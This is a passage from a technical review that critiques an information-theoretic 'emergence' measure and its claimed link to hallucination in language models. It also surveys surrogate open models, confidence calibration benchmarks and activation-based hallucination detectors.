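Here $T$ is the number of tokens. The "macro" activations $h^{\text{ma}}$ are those of the last token when the model processes the whole sequence, and the "micro" activations $h^{\text{mi},t}$ are those of token $t$ when the model processes it alone.

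Chen and colleagues give the example of "large language model", which has three tokens. The macro term uses the activations at "model" after the model has read all three words. For the micro terms, the model reads "large", "language" and "model" separately. IE is the macro term minus the average of the three micro terms. A positive value is meant to show that the layer reduces uncertainty more for the phrase than for its separate words, which the researchers take as a sign that the layer captures meaning.

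A single phrase has no mutual information, because there is no uncertainty about what it is. Computing IE therefore requires a large collection of three-token phrases, to measure how the activations vary across them. The result describes a model together with a collection of texts. IE doesn't score individual answers, so it can't be used as a detector or have an AUROC.

A second example from the paper shows how a whole can carry information that its parts lack. Suppose a layer receives three random bits and outputs three new ones. With probability $\gamma$ it preserves their parity (whether their sum is odd or even). If $\gamma$ is 1 and the input is 000, the output is 000, 011, 101 or 110 with equal probability. Each output bit is 0 half the time whatever the matching input bit was, so the micro terms are zero. But the mutual information between the input and output parities is 1 bit if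 $\gamma$ is 1, and about 0.53 bits if $\gamma$ is 0.9. IE has the same value because the micro terms it subtracts are zero.

But IE is also positive when nothing has emerged. If a layer copies two fair coin flips, the two flips together carry 2 bits and each carries 1. The average is 1, so IE is 1 bit, even though the layer hasn't combined the flips.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a stricter test that subtracts the sum of the parts' information instead of the average:

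$$\Psi = I(V; V') - \sum_k I(X_k; V')$$

$V$ describes the whole system now, $V'$ describes it at the next step, and $X_k$ is one of the parts. For the copied coin flips this gives 2 − (1 + 1) = 0, and for the parity example with $\gamma$ at 0.9 it still gives 0.53. However, if several parts carry the same information, the sum counts it several times, so the result can be negative even when there is real emergence.

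Subtracting only an average makes IE grow with the length of the text. There are more possible eight-word openings than one-word openings, so IE would rise with length even in a layer that only copied its input. The rise that Chen and colleagues found with each token of a sentence therefore doesn't show that IE tracks meaning, although they treat it as evidence that it does.

### Emergent abilities

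Elsewhere in research on language models, "emergence" usually refers to abilities that small models lack and large ones have. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) traces this usage to a 2022 definition. On three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Some of these jumps become gradual when the score gives partial credit, though researchers disagree about how widely this applies.

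IE doesn't require a comparison between small and large models, and Chen and colleagues say it means something entirely different from emergence defined by that comparison. They still looked for a connection between the two by testing eight models, with roughly 100 million to 20 billion parameters, on eight arithmetic tasks. IE and accuracy both rose steeply as the models approached 10 billion parameters.

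Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the term for a model that succeeds at a task by forming a new, simplified internal description of its input. A high IE doesn't show that a model has done this either, as the copied coin flips demonstrate.

### Estimating IE

Each list of activations has a thousand or more numbers, so nobody can tabulate the probabilities that the formula needs. Chen and colleagues estimate the mutual information with a neural network, a method that Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018:

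1. Run the language model on about 300,000 sequences of equal length, and record the activations at one token position in two neighbouring layers.
2. Make real pairs, in which both lists of activations come from the same sequence, and mismatched pairs, in which they come from different sequences.
3. Train a small network $f$ to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to mismatched ones.
4. Compute the estimate from the scores of $N$ pairs of each kind:

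$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{real}} f - \ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{mismatched}} e^{f}\right)$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. If the two layers share no information, the network can't distinguish the pairs and the estimate is about zero. Chen and colleagues repeat this for every pair of neighbouring layers and average the results. Each estimate takes about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

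The sequences must have equal length so that a given position plays the same role in all of them. Ordinary datasets don't meet this condition, so the researchers built their own. They chose 25 countries whose names are single tokens and wrote out all 303,600 ordered lists of four different ones, such as "France, Mexico, Egypt, Russia,". They made similar lists from 16 animals and 15 colours, and also took 300,000 eight-token sentence openings from each of two question-and-answer datasets.

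### The hallucination result

The hallucination test gave GPT2-XL a list of one to seven examples to continue. The researchers generated 1,000 samples and counted a continuation as accurate if it was a new item in the right category.

| Examples shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IE | 4.0 | 8.3 | 13.0 | 26.8 | 61.6 | 82.5 | 71.5 |
| Standard deviation of IE | <0.01 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
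| Accuracy, countries | 0% | 54% | 74% | 88% | 46% | 22% | 23% |
| Accuracy, animals | 0% | 45% | 69% | 76% | 64% | 36% | 34% |
| Accuracy, colours | 0% | 37% | 67% | 72% | 73% | 47% | 38% |
| Accuracy, Asian countries only | 0% | 3% | 4% | 15% | 35% | 85% | 79% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model is more likely to be inaccurate when IE stops growing and its standard deviation peaks. They suggest that this could help people detect and reduce hallucination.

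The typical mistake was repetition. In one example, GPT2-XL listed several countries correctly and then wrote "United States of America" four times in a row. This breaks the pattern but isn't a false statement, so the result provides little evidence about factuality errors, even if the correlation is real.

The correlation depends heavily on the type of list. A rank correlation of +1 means the seven points are in the same order on both quantities, and −1 means they are in opposite orders. If a high standard deviation went with more mistakes, its correlation with accuracy would be clearly negative. The table below shows this correlation, calculated from the published figures, and includes three more lists with a pattern the model had to follow.

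| List | All seven points | Without the one-example point |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | −0.11 | −0.77 |
| Animals | +0.04 | −0.54 |
| Colours | +0.46 | +0.14 |
| Asian countries | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| European countries | +0.96 | +0.94 |
| Animals in order of size | +0.89 | +0.89 |
| Items in alphabetical order | +0.82 | +0.71 |

Leaving out the one-example point is reasonable because a single country barely indicates what the model should do next. Without that point, the correlation for countries is −0.77, but with only six points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in ten.

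For the four patterned lists, accuracy was higher when the standard deviation was higher. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model needing more examples to recognise a complex pattern. That is plausible, but the same IE signal would then accompany failure on one task and success on another. The comparison is also rough, because the paper gives only one row of IE values, does not say which lists they came from, and gives none specifically for the patterned lists.

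Ranking the seven points by IE or by its standard deviation gives the same order, which is almost the order of the number of examples. The data therefore can't show whether the mistakes are related to unstable IE, high IE or a long list. The timing doesn't fit well either, because accuracy on countries fell by almost half between four and five examples, while IE was still rising fast.

### Values above the possible maximum

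A model computes the same activations each time it processes the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. The only random step is sampling the next token. The activations therefore can't contain more information than the text, so the mutual information between two layers can't be higher than the entropy of the text.

Four different countries drawn from 25 can form 303,600 ordered lists, which gives an entropy of $\log_2 303{,}600$ = 18.2 bits. Seven countries give 31.2 bits. The reported IE values for four and seven examples are both higher, at 26.8 and 71.5. Lists of countries also have the highest entropy, since seven animals give 25.8 bits and seven colours 25.0.

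The correct IE values should be lower still, because the formula subtracts the information in single tokens. With one example, the macro and micro terms are the same and IE should be zero. The table has 4.0, so the published values probably leave out the subtraction.

These limits assume that the values are in bits and that they are averages over layers, as the paper states. Adding the layers together instead would allow higher totals. But the paper's more detailed results for countries suggest that its description is accurate, because the values for one country match the entropy almost exactly:

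| Countries in the list | Entropy of the text | GPT2-large | GPT2-XL | Gemma | OpenLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.64 | 4.64 | 4.69 | 4.64 | 4.69 |
| 2 | 9.23 | 9.44 | 9.46 | 9.44 | 9.47 |
| 3 | 13.75 | 15.09 | 15.32 | 15.27 | 15.29 |
| 4 | 18.21 | 27.59 | 28.44 | 44.08 | 52.28 |

The four models are in order of size, from 0.8 to 3 billion parameters. Their IE estimates barely differ for lists of one to three countries, where the estimates are roughly right, and differ a lot only for lists of four, where all the estimates are impossible. Chen and colleagues still conclude that larger models have higher IE.

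Other results in the paper also suggest that the estimates are unreliable. Adding a space before the fourth country changed GPT2-XL's value at the final comma from 29.5 to 5.2. The researchers take this as evidence that language models are sensitive to prompt format, but the number of possible lists was the same, so the entropy was still 18.2 bits. The paper also reports how much IE rose with each extra country. For GPT2-XL, these increases add up to about 34 at seven countries, less than half the 71.5 in the hallucination table, and in this version IE never falls.

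### How the estimator overshoots

The estimate can go wrong when no mismatched pair looks like a real one. In the example of the 303,600 lists of four countries, some mismatched pairs do look real after the first country, because about one in 25 comes from two lists that begin with the same country. The model's activations are identical for those two lists at that point, so the network $f$ can't distinguish such a pair from a real one. If it gives real pairs a very high score, it must give these mismatched pairs a high score too, which increases the term that the formula subtracts.

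These accidental matches become rarer as the lists get longer. After two countries they make up one pair in 600, or about 506 pairs in the whole set. After three there are about 22. After four there are none, because every list occurs only once and the method requires mismatched pairs to come from different lists.

The network can then give every real pair a score of 50 and every mismatched pair a score of 0, which makes the estimate 50 nats, or 72 bits. If the pairing were truly random, a list would be paired with itself about once in 303,600 pairs. That pair would add about $e^{50}/303{,}600$ to the average inside the logarithm, and the estimate would fall to 12.6 nats, or 18.2 bits, which is the correct value.

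This could explain why the estimates are almost right for one or two countries, about 10% too high for three, and far too high for four. The results for animals and colours support this explanation. For GPT2-XL, GPT2-large and OpenLlama, the biggest jump in IE came with the fourth country, but with the fifth animal and fifth colour. There are fewer animals and colours to choose from, so lists of four still repeat often in a sample of about 300,000, while most lists of five don't. Gemma was a partial exception, since its biggest jumps for animals and colours came with the sixth item.

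The estimator doesn't always overshoot. On ordinary sentences, GPT2-XL's values levelled off at about 17 to 18 bits. Chen and colleagues suggest that IE converges around the sixth token of natural text. But a sample of 300,000 different sequences can carry at most 18.2 bits, so the plateau may only reflect the sample size. Doubling the sample would test this, because it would raise the limit by exactly one bit.

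McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, describe the general problem that extremely rare events can dominate the average of $e^f$, but a sample will usually miss them. They prove that without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee from $N$ samples that the mutual information is higher than $2\ln N + 5$ nats. For 300,000 samples, this limit is 43.6 bits. Guaranteeing 71.5 bits would take at least 4.7 billion samples.

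They also found a mistake in Belghazi and colleagues' proof that a manageable number of samples would be enough. When they tested the neural method on data with 106 nats of mutual information, it estimated 35, and a closely related method estimated 62. Both methods were highly unstable, especially when the mutual information was large.

Those estimates were too low, whereas most of the questionable IE values are too high. The likely reason is that McAllester and Stratos gave their network new samples at every step, so it couldn't memorise them, while Chen and colleagues train theirs for 10,000 rounds on the same 300,000 sequences. Chen and colleagues also keep the highest value the network reaches and don't test it on held-out sequences.

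The instability could also explain the hallucination result more simply. Longer lists contain more information, which makes the estimates less stable. The standard deviation of IE could therefore rise with the number of examples even if nothing unusual happened inside the language model.

### Why a better estimator isn't enough

Even a perfect estimate of IE would reveal almost nothing about the model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in standard language models, two different prompts almost never produce the same activations at the last token. Exceptions are mathematically possible, but a model with random starting weights and ordinary training has zero probability of having one. The paper also found no matches among about 5 billion pairs of prompts on models including GPT-2 and Gemma, or among over 343 billion closely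 related pairs on each of two models.

The activations at each layer therefore identify the text completely (except before the first layer, where the last token's activations don't yet reflect the earlier words). The mutual information between two layers is then equal to the entropy of the text collection, and IE reduces to

$$E = H(\text{sequence}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} H(\text{token}_t)$$

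The model's weights don't appear in this formula, so GPT-2 and a much more reliable model have the same true IE if they are given the same collection of texts.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, identified the same problem in earlier research on how mutual information changes during training. They showed that in deterministic networks with discrete inputs, the mutual information between the input and a layer is constant, whatever the weights, so the changes reported earlier must have been estimation errors.

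Goldfeld and colleagues found that those faulty estimates still tracked how closely the network grouped similar inputs together. Estimated IE might likewise partly reflect how a model organises its activations. In the conference version of their paper, Chen and colleagues shuffled the words of ordinary sentences, and the macro term for GPT2-XL at the seventh token fell from 17.3 to 11.6 bits. Random shuffling can't reduce the entropy of a set of whole sentences, so the drop probably comes from the estimator. It may still reflect a real difference in how the model represents ordinary and shuffled sentences.

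Estimated IE could therefore be related to hallucination even though true IE isn't. In that case the estimator's settings would be part of the measure, and a different network or number of training rounds could give a different result. Goldfeld and colleagues' cleaner solution is to add a little random noise to the activations. The activations for similar inputs then overlap, and the mutual information depends on how well the model separates those inputs. In one experiment, on networks far smaller than a language model, they needed about 4 million samples for good accuracy.

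### Other measures of emergence

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) tested a different emergence measure against performance. They looked at attention heads, the components of a layer that combine information from different tokens. For each pair of heads, they estimated redundancy (information that both heads carry) and synergy (information available only from the two together, as in the parity example). Synergy was most prominent in the middle layers, a pattern that was absent before training.

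They then added random noise to a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when they disturbed the most synergistic heads and least when they disturbed the most redundant ones. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation across seven points, because they changed the models and observed the effect. But damaging important parts of a model could cause many kinds of failure, and a lower mathematics score doesn't show that the model hallucinates more.

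More emergence doesn't necessarily mean better performance, either. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which AI agents in groups of ten each proposed a number, trying to make the group's total match a hidden target. Groups did better only when they had both synergy and redundancy, and neither predicted success on its own.

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) objects to emergence measures based on mutual information because their results depend on how varied the starting state is. In a chain of components that only copy their input, more varied inputs increase mutual information, even though the components work the same way. IE has this problem too. When Chen and colleagues reduced the number of countries from 25 to 15, the IE value for four countries in GPT2-XL fell from 28.4 to 17.2, with no change to the model.

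*Neuron-based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models* (2024) proposes another measure, based on patterns in how neurons interact, and uses it to track a model's abilities during training. None of these studies tested a measure against hallucination.

### Applying IE to GPT-4 and Claude

For closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, Chen and colleagues use a method that needs only output text:

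1. Collect the closed model's answers to a set of questions.
2. Cut the answers into sequences of equal length and run them through a small open model, either GPT2-XL or Gemma.
3. Estimate IE from the small model's activations.

| Source of the text | Model that reads it | IE at the first token | IE at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT2-XL | 10.9 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4 | GPT2-XL | 11.3 | 39.2 |
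| Claude 3 Opus | GPT2-XL | 12.6 | 45.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT2-XL | 11.4 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | GPT2-XL | 11.2 | 36.6 |
| People | Gemma | 9.5 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4 | Gemma | 12.1 | 40.6 |

Chen and colleagues call this a promising way to estimate how well large closed models capture meaning. But the closed model only supplies the text. The IE values are computed from the activations of GPT2-XL or Gemma, so identical answers from a person and from Claude would get the same score.

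The results might still help distinguish human writing from AI writing, another application the researchers propose, but their explanation is doubtful. They argue that language models choose likely words, which reduces entropy more and so raises IE. More predictable text has less entropy to begin with, so its true IE should usually be lower. If the samples contained about 300,000 sequences, as in the other experiments, they are also too small to support the differences between models. The estimates for GPT-4, Claude and Llama are about 2 to 2.5 times the 18.2 bits that such a sample can carry.

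IE can't distinguish true answers from false ones either, at least in its exact form. Suppose a model answers thousands of questions about capital cities correctly, and someone swaps "Canberra" and "Ottawa" everywhere in its answers. Many of the answers are now false, but different answers remain different, and each occurs as often as the one it replaced. The entropies of the sequences and of the single tokens therefore don't change, and neither does the exact IE. An estimate might change because GPT2-XL has learned which capital belongs to which country, but this would need to be tested.

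The paper doesn't report an error rate for the answers from GPT-4, Claude or Llama, so there is nothing to compare their IE values with.

### A study that would test the link

A useful study would first fix the estimator by training it on one set of sequences, computing IE on another, and allowing mismatched pairs to match by chance. The researchers could then test it on lists of countries with known entropy, where the estimates should be close to 4.6, 9.2, 13.8 and 18.2 bits. If the estimator fails this test, there is no point in using it on answers from GPT-6 or Claude.

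The researchers should then compare about 30 closed models from several companies. That would give them roughly an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between IE and the hallucination rate, or a lower chance if many of the models are closely related. Every model would answer the same questions, under settings as similar as the companies allow. The researchers would state in advance whether they expect more hallucination when IE is high, low or unstable.

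The sequences would have to include the facts being tested. The first eight tokens of an answer could be "The capital city of Australia is the city", which stops before the model names the city. A fixed short format, such as a full sentence that ends with the answer, would let the researchers align the answers and grade them. They would have to report abstentions separately, because a model that often repeats "I don't know" produces less varied text and would tend to have a lower IE for that reason alone.

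Collecting 300,000 sequences of eight tokens requires 2.4 million output tokens per model, which many research groups can afford. The answers could come from many different questions, and the researchers would need to grade only a random sample of perhaps 1,000 per model. The paper lists 11 pairs of neighbouring layers for GPT2-XL. With that many pairs and 40 minutes per estimate, the macro term would take about seven hours per model, or nine days for all 30 models on one graphics card.

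IE would also have to predict hallucination better than simpler measures do on the same answers. Besides length, the most important comparison is with the variety of the text, which researchers can estimate by counting distinct answers or by measuring how much a standard compression program shrinks the file. If IE predicts hallucination no better than compressed file size, the neural network adds nothing. The researchers should also repeat the analysis using a second open model to process the text, since a ranking of closed models that depends on whether they use GPT2-XL or Gemma wouldn't be much use.

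Any relationship that survives should then hold for new models. The researchers could also run a parallel test on open models, computing IE from the activations of the model that wrote the answers and comparing it with the value from GPT2-XL. IE will most likely do no better than the compressed file, because the exact quantity depends only on how varied the answers are, and wrong answers can be as varied as right ones.

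## Using an open model to stand in for a closed one

A surrogate model is an open model whose internals or probabilities researchers use to draw conclusions about a closed one. GPT2-XL serves as a surrogate when researchers compute IE for GPT-4 by running GPT-4's text through it. Other researchers have used surrogates to predict which of a closed model's answers are wrong, and have checked those predictions against graded answers.

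### Borrowing Llama's probabilities

An early test dates from 2023, when neither GPT-4 nor Claude returned log-probabilities. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, used the open model Llama 2 to score GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask GPT-4 the question, and have it state its confidence in the same reply, from 0 to 1.
2. Give Llama 2 the same question, and record the probability it assigns to the option it chooses.
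3. Use Llama's probability as the confidence score for GPT-4's answer, or take a weighted average of the two numbers.

Llama never sees GPT-4's answer, and the two models may have chosen different options.

Shrivastava and colleagues mainly report a measure they call AUC, which is easy to confuse with AUROC. It is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, where coverage is the share of questions the system answers, starting with those that have the highest confidence scores:

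$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 A(c)\,dc$$

$A(c)$ is the accuracy on the fraction $c$ of answers with the highest confidence. Suppose a model gets three of four questions right. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the accuracy is 100% on the top one, two and three answers and 75% on all four, so the average is 94%. If the wrong answer has the highest confidence, the average is 48%.

Random confidence scores give the same expected accuracy at every coverage, so the chance score is the model's overall accuracy, not 50%. For GPT-4, that was 73.5%. At that accuracy, even a perfect ranking would score only about 96%, because higher coverage eventually includes the wrong answers.

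These are the averages over 12 question sets, which covered subjects such as law, medicine and physics:

| Source of the confidence score | AUC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 73.5% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.650 |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1% | 0.657 |
| Both | 83.4% | 0.699 |
| GPT-4's stated confidence, sampled five times | 82.8% | 0.719 |
| Five samples and Llama 2's probability | 84.6% | 0.741 |

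The best result, 84.6%, requires sampling GPT-4 repeatedly as well as using Llama, which contributes 1.8 points. Measured by AUROC, Llama's probability alone is barely better than GPT-4's stated confidence.

Much of the benefit of combining GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama's probabilities comes from breaking ties. GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of the questions and used only eight different values, while Llama's probabilities had 1,456. When Shrivastava and colleagues gave Llama a weight of just 0.001, which does little more than order the answers that GPT-4 had tied, the AUC rose to 83.0%. This was most of the gain from the best weight they found, 0.4.

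### Why a weaker model can help

Llama 2 was less accurate than GPT-4, but the two tended to get the same questions right. The correlation was 0.39 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.19 for the 13-billion-parameter one, which was a worse surrogate. When Llama spreads its probability over several options, GPT-4 often gets the question wrong.

Using a surrogate can work even if the surrogate provides no information about GPT-4 beyond the difficulty of the question. As with answer length, a score that only separates easy questions from hard ones can have an AUROC well above 0.5 and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones among the hard questions.

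Llama's probability is a poor guide to GPT-4's errors on questions that look easy but aren't. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, it had an AUROC of about 0.54, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4's stated confidence. A misconception common in training text could well lead to both a high probability from Llama and a false answer from GPT-4.

### Stated confidence in newer models

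Stated confidence needs no surrogate and works with any closed model, so it matters whether it is more reliable in newer models. It can be judged on calibration or on ranking. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, which it can do without being calibrated.

In July 2026 ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were calculations or spatial puzzles. Others were nearly impossible to answer from memory, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$ (1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong):

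$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81, so lower is better. Picking one of four options at random and always stating 25% scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

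The Brier score also rewards getting more answers right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence on every question. Its actual score of 0.103 is better, so its confidence carries some information about which answers are wrong.

Harder questions produce much worse calibration. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks models on 2,500 expert-level questions and reports each model's calibration error, the typical gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. The most accurate model gets 54.8% of the questions right and has a calibration error of 39 points. The next two get 46.5% and 46.4% right, but their errors are 20 and 51 points. Calibration has improved since the test came out. At that time, Scale Labs found errors above 80 points in models that got fewer than 10% of the questions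 right.

If a model were perfectly calibrated, an outsider could estimate its error rate without an answer key by subtracting its average stated confidence from 100%. For a poorly calibrated model, this estimate can be far too low. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a study from the company Toryx, Sánchez (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on questions that required combining facts from financial documents, but answered about 82% of them correctly. The method would have estimated an error rate of about 2%, when the actual rate was about 18%.

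Comparing models by their stated confidence is no safer. In Sánchez's easier chart-reading test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average stated confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its average stated confidence was only 89%.

A model's confidence estimates can still give a useful ranking when they are far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis and state its chance of solving each one. For the 87 problems in the main analysis, its forecasts added up to about 54 solutions, but it found nine. The forecasts still had an AUROC of 0.714 for predicting which problems it would solve, though with only nine successes the 95% interval runs from roughly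 0.52 to 0.91. This is only indirect evidence about hallucination, because the model was forecasting whether it could find a proof rather than judging an answer already given.

Stated confidence is therefore a poor way to estimate a hallucination rate, but it may help a user decide which answers to check first.

### Do open and closed models agree?

The more closely a surrogate resembles the closed model, the more useful it is. Chlenski and colleagues measured this resemblance at several levels, using eleven models and four sets of classification questions. Their main set was BoolQ, in which a model reads a passage and answers a true-or-false question about it.

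They started from the log-odds of each model's answer:

$$\ell(x) = \ln P(\text{true} \mid x) - \ln P(\text{false} \mid x)$$

A model that gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and "false" 0.1 has log-odds of 2.2. Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between the log-odds of the surrogate $S$ and those of the target $T$ over all the questions:

$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T)$$

To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, Chlenski and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how far the log-odds moved. This change is the sentence's attribution, $\Delta\ell$. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of "true" from 0.9 to 0.6, the log-odds fall from 2.2 to 0.4 and the attribution is 1.8. Attribution fidelity compares these changes across the two models:

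$$F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T)$$

Both measures need log-probabilities but no access to model internals. On BoolQ, the median agreement between open surrogates and closed targets was 0.67 for predictions and 0.40 for attributions. Random variation between runs explains almost none of the disagreement on attributions, since repeated runs of the same model agreed closely.

Half of those pairs involved targets that aren't really closed. Three of the six "closed" models were large Llama models that Chlenski and colleagues used through an online service because they lacked the computing power to run them. The other three were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

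### Holding the correct answer fixed

The 0.67 is weaker evidence for surrogates than it appears, because much of it only reflects that both models usually get the answer right. Suppose the correct answer is "true" for half the questions, and two accurate models give "true" log-odds that average +3 on those questions and −3 on the rest. Within each half, the two models' log-odds vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5. The squared correlation over all the questions is then 0.64, even though one model's confidence doesn't help predict the other's once the correct answer is known.

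Chlenski and colleagues tested for this by comparing only questions with the same correct answer. The table shows the medians for open surrogates and closed targets:

| Questions compared | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.15 | 0.49 |

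Agreement on attributions changes less because each attribution compares a model with itself on the same question, which mostly cancels the effect of the correct answer.

The remaining correlation in the second and third rows probably arises partly because the same questions are hard for both models, which is also what made Llama useful for GPT-4. Among questions whose answer is "true", low log-odds mean a model is unsure or wrong, and the two models often have low log-odds on the same questions. When both models are right, their confidence agrees little. Part of that last drop is a statistical effect, because removing the wrong answers narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower any correlation.

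### Why similar attention isn't a similar reason

Attention weights are internal numbers that set how much each earlier token contributes when a model updates the activations at a later one. They were similar across the open models, with a median squared correlation of 0.90, but an open model's attention weights explained only about 0.1% of the variation in a closed model's attributions.

One reason is that attention has no sign. Suppose a passage says a bridge closed in 2019 and the question is whether it is open. Two models may both give that sentence a lot of weight, but the weight doesn't show whether the sentence pushes the answer towards "true" or "false". It also doesn't show whether the answer would change without the sentence, since another sentence may contain the same information.

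Average attention predicts other models' attributions slightly better when their sign is ignored. It explained 20% of the variation in their size, or 14% when Chlenski and colleagues counted only sentences from the passage.

Deleting a sentence changed the final activations by similar amounts in different open models (0.84), but how closely those changes aligned with the direction that separates "true" from "false" was much less consistent across models (0.20). Some of the agreement on size is trivial, because deleting the instructions at the start of the prompt disrupts every model. For passage sentences alone, the agreement on size was 0.60.

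Surrogates usually identified the most important sentence when the answer depended heavily on one. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the answer of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, depended on a single sentence. In the top third, Qwen's most influential sentence matched GPT-4o's 82% of the time. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched GPT-4o 63% of the time, and chance was 29%. On the remaining questions, Qwen matched GPT-4o only 47% of the time.

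The match was much worse when the closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, and these are the errors a tester would most like to explain. In that top third, when a closed model gave a wrong answer, the two models agreed on the top sentence 66% to 80% of the time if Qwen gave the same answer, but only 40% to 49% of the time if Qwen answered correctly. An open model can therefore help explain a closed model's mistake mainly when it makes the same mistake.

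### A fact that only the closed model has learned

These results are consistent with the idea that a surrogate can flag hard questions but can't reveal the closed model's own state. This limitation becomes obvious if the two models have learned different facts.

Suppose a company trains a closed model on a private archive that gives the opening date of a small museum. The open model's training data doesn't include the date, so the model spreads its probability over many possibilities. The closed model answers correctly, but the open model's score flags the answer as doubtful. If the company then retrains the closed model without the archive and the new version gives a wrong date, the score for the question stays the same, because it is calculated from the open model alone.

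The opposite error is also possible. If the archive misprints the date of a famous event, the closed model may repeat the misprint while the open model assigns a high probability to the correct date. Shrivastava and colleagues' method would then attach high confidence to the closed model's false answer, because it uses Llama's confidence in its own answer.

The closed model's stated confidence could help in the museum example, because it comes from the model that may or may not have learned the date. This is a good reason to combine the two scores. For the misprint, it would be better to run the open model on the closed model's answer, since it could assign that answer a low probability.

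### Open models that read the answers

Several recent detectors feed a finished answer to an open model and look for signs of hallucination in the open model's activations, so they work on text from any source, including closed models.

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) tested seven small open models, each of which read a source document, a question and an answer. A classifier then combined 18 kinds of signal, including how much the model attended to the source and the score from HHEM, the grader behind Vectara's leaderboard.

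The reader's size made little difference. On RAGTruth answers that the classifier hadn't trained on, each reader's best AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.84, though the largest reader had 18 times as many parameters as the smallest. For the two best readers, AUROC was higher on GPT-4's answers (0.85) than on those of the other five models that wrote the text. But the classifier had trained on other RAGTruth answers, including some from GPT-4.

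The detectors transferred less well to LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets that Singh and colleagues kept out of training, where the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.77. Depending on the reader, six to nine signals reversed direction, so values that had indicated hallucination now indicated a sound answer. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the length of the sources, which averaged about 3,000 characters in the new data but were cut to 1,200 in training. All seven readers also did worse than MiniCheck-FT5, an existing model that classifies the text directly. Its average of sensitivity and specificity was 75%, compared with 67% to 70% for the readers.

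Attention to the source was the most useful signal on RAGTruth. This is compatible with the findings on BoolQ, because Singh and colleagues used the reader model's attention to judge whether an answer matches a document, not to explain why another model wrote it. The document and the answer contain everything needed to find a faithfulness error, so access to the model that wrote the answer is less important. *CORTEX* (2026) uses the same arrangement to look for hallucinations token by token in answers that a closed model bases on retrieved documents.

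Factuality errors are harder to detect because there is no document to check the answer against. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations in long answers. When a probe on one open model was used to check another open model's answers, its AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. On Llama-3.3-70B's own answers, the best probe on that model scored 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy.

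The labels behind those scores came from Claude with web search, and some are wrong. When Obeso and colleagues planted false details in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. If 20% of the details in ordinary answers were false and Claude made errors at the same rates, about 44% of its "hallucinated" labels would be wrong. A probe could therefore score well partly by learning Claude's mistakes.

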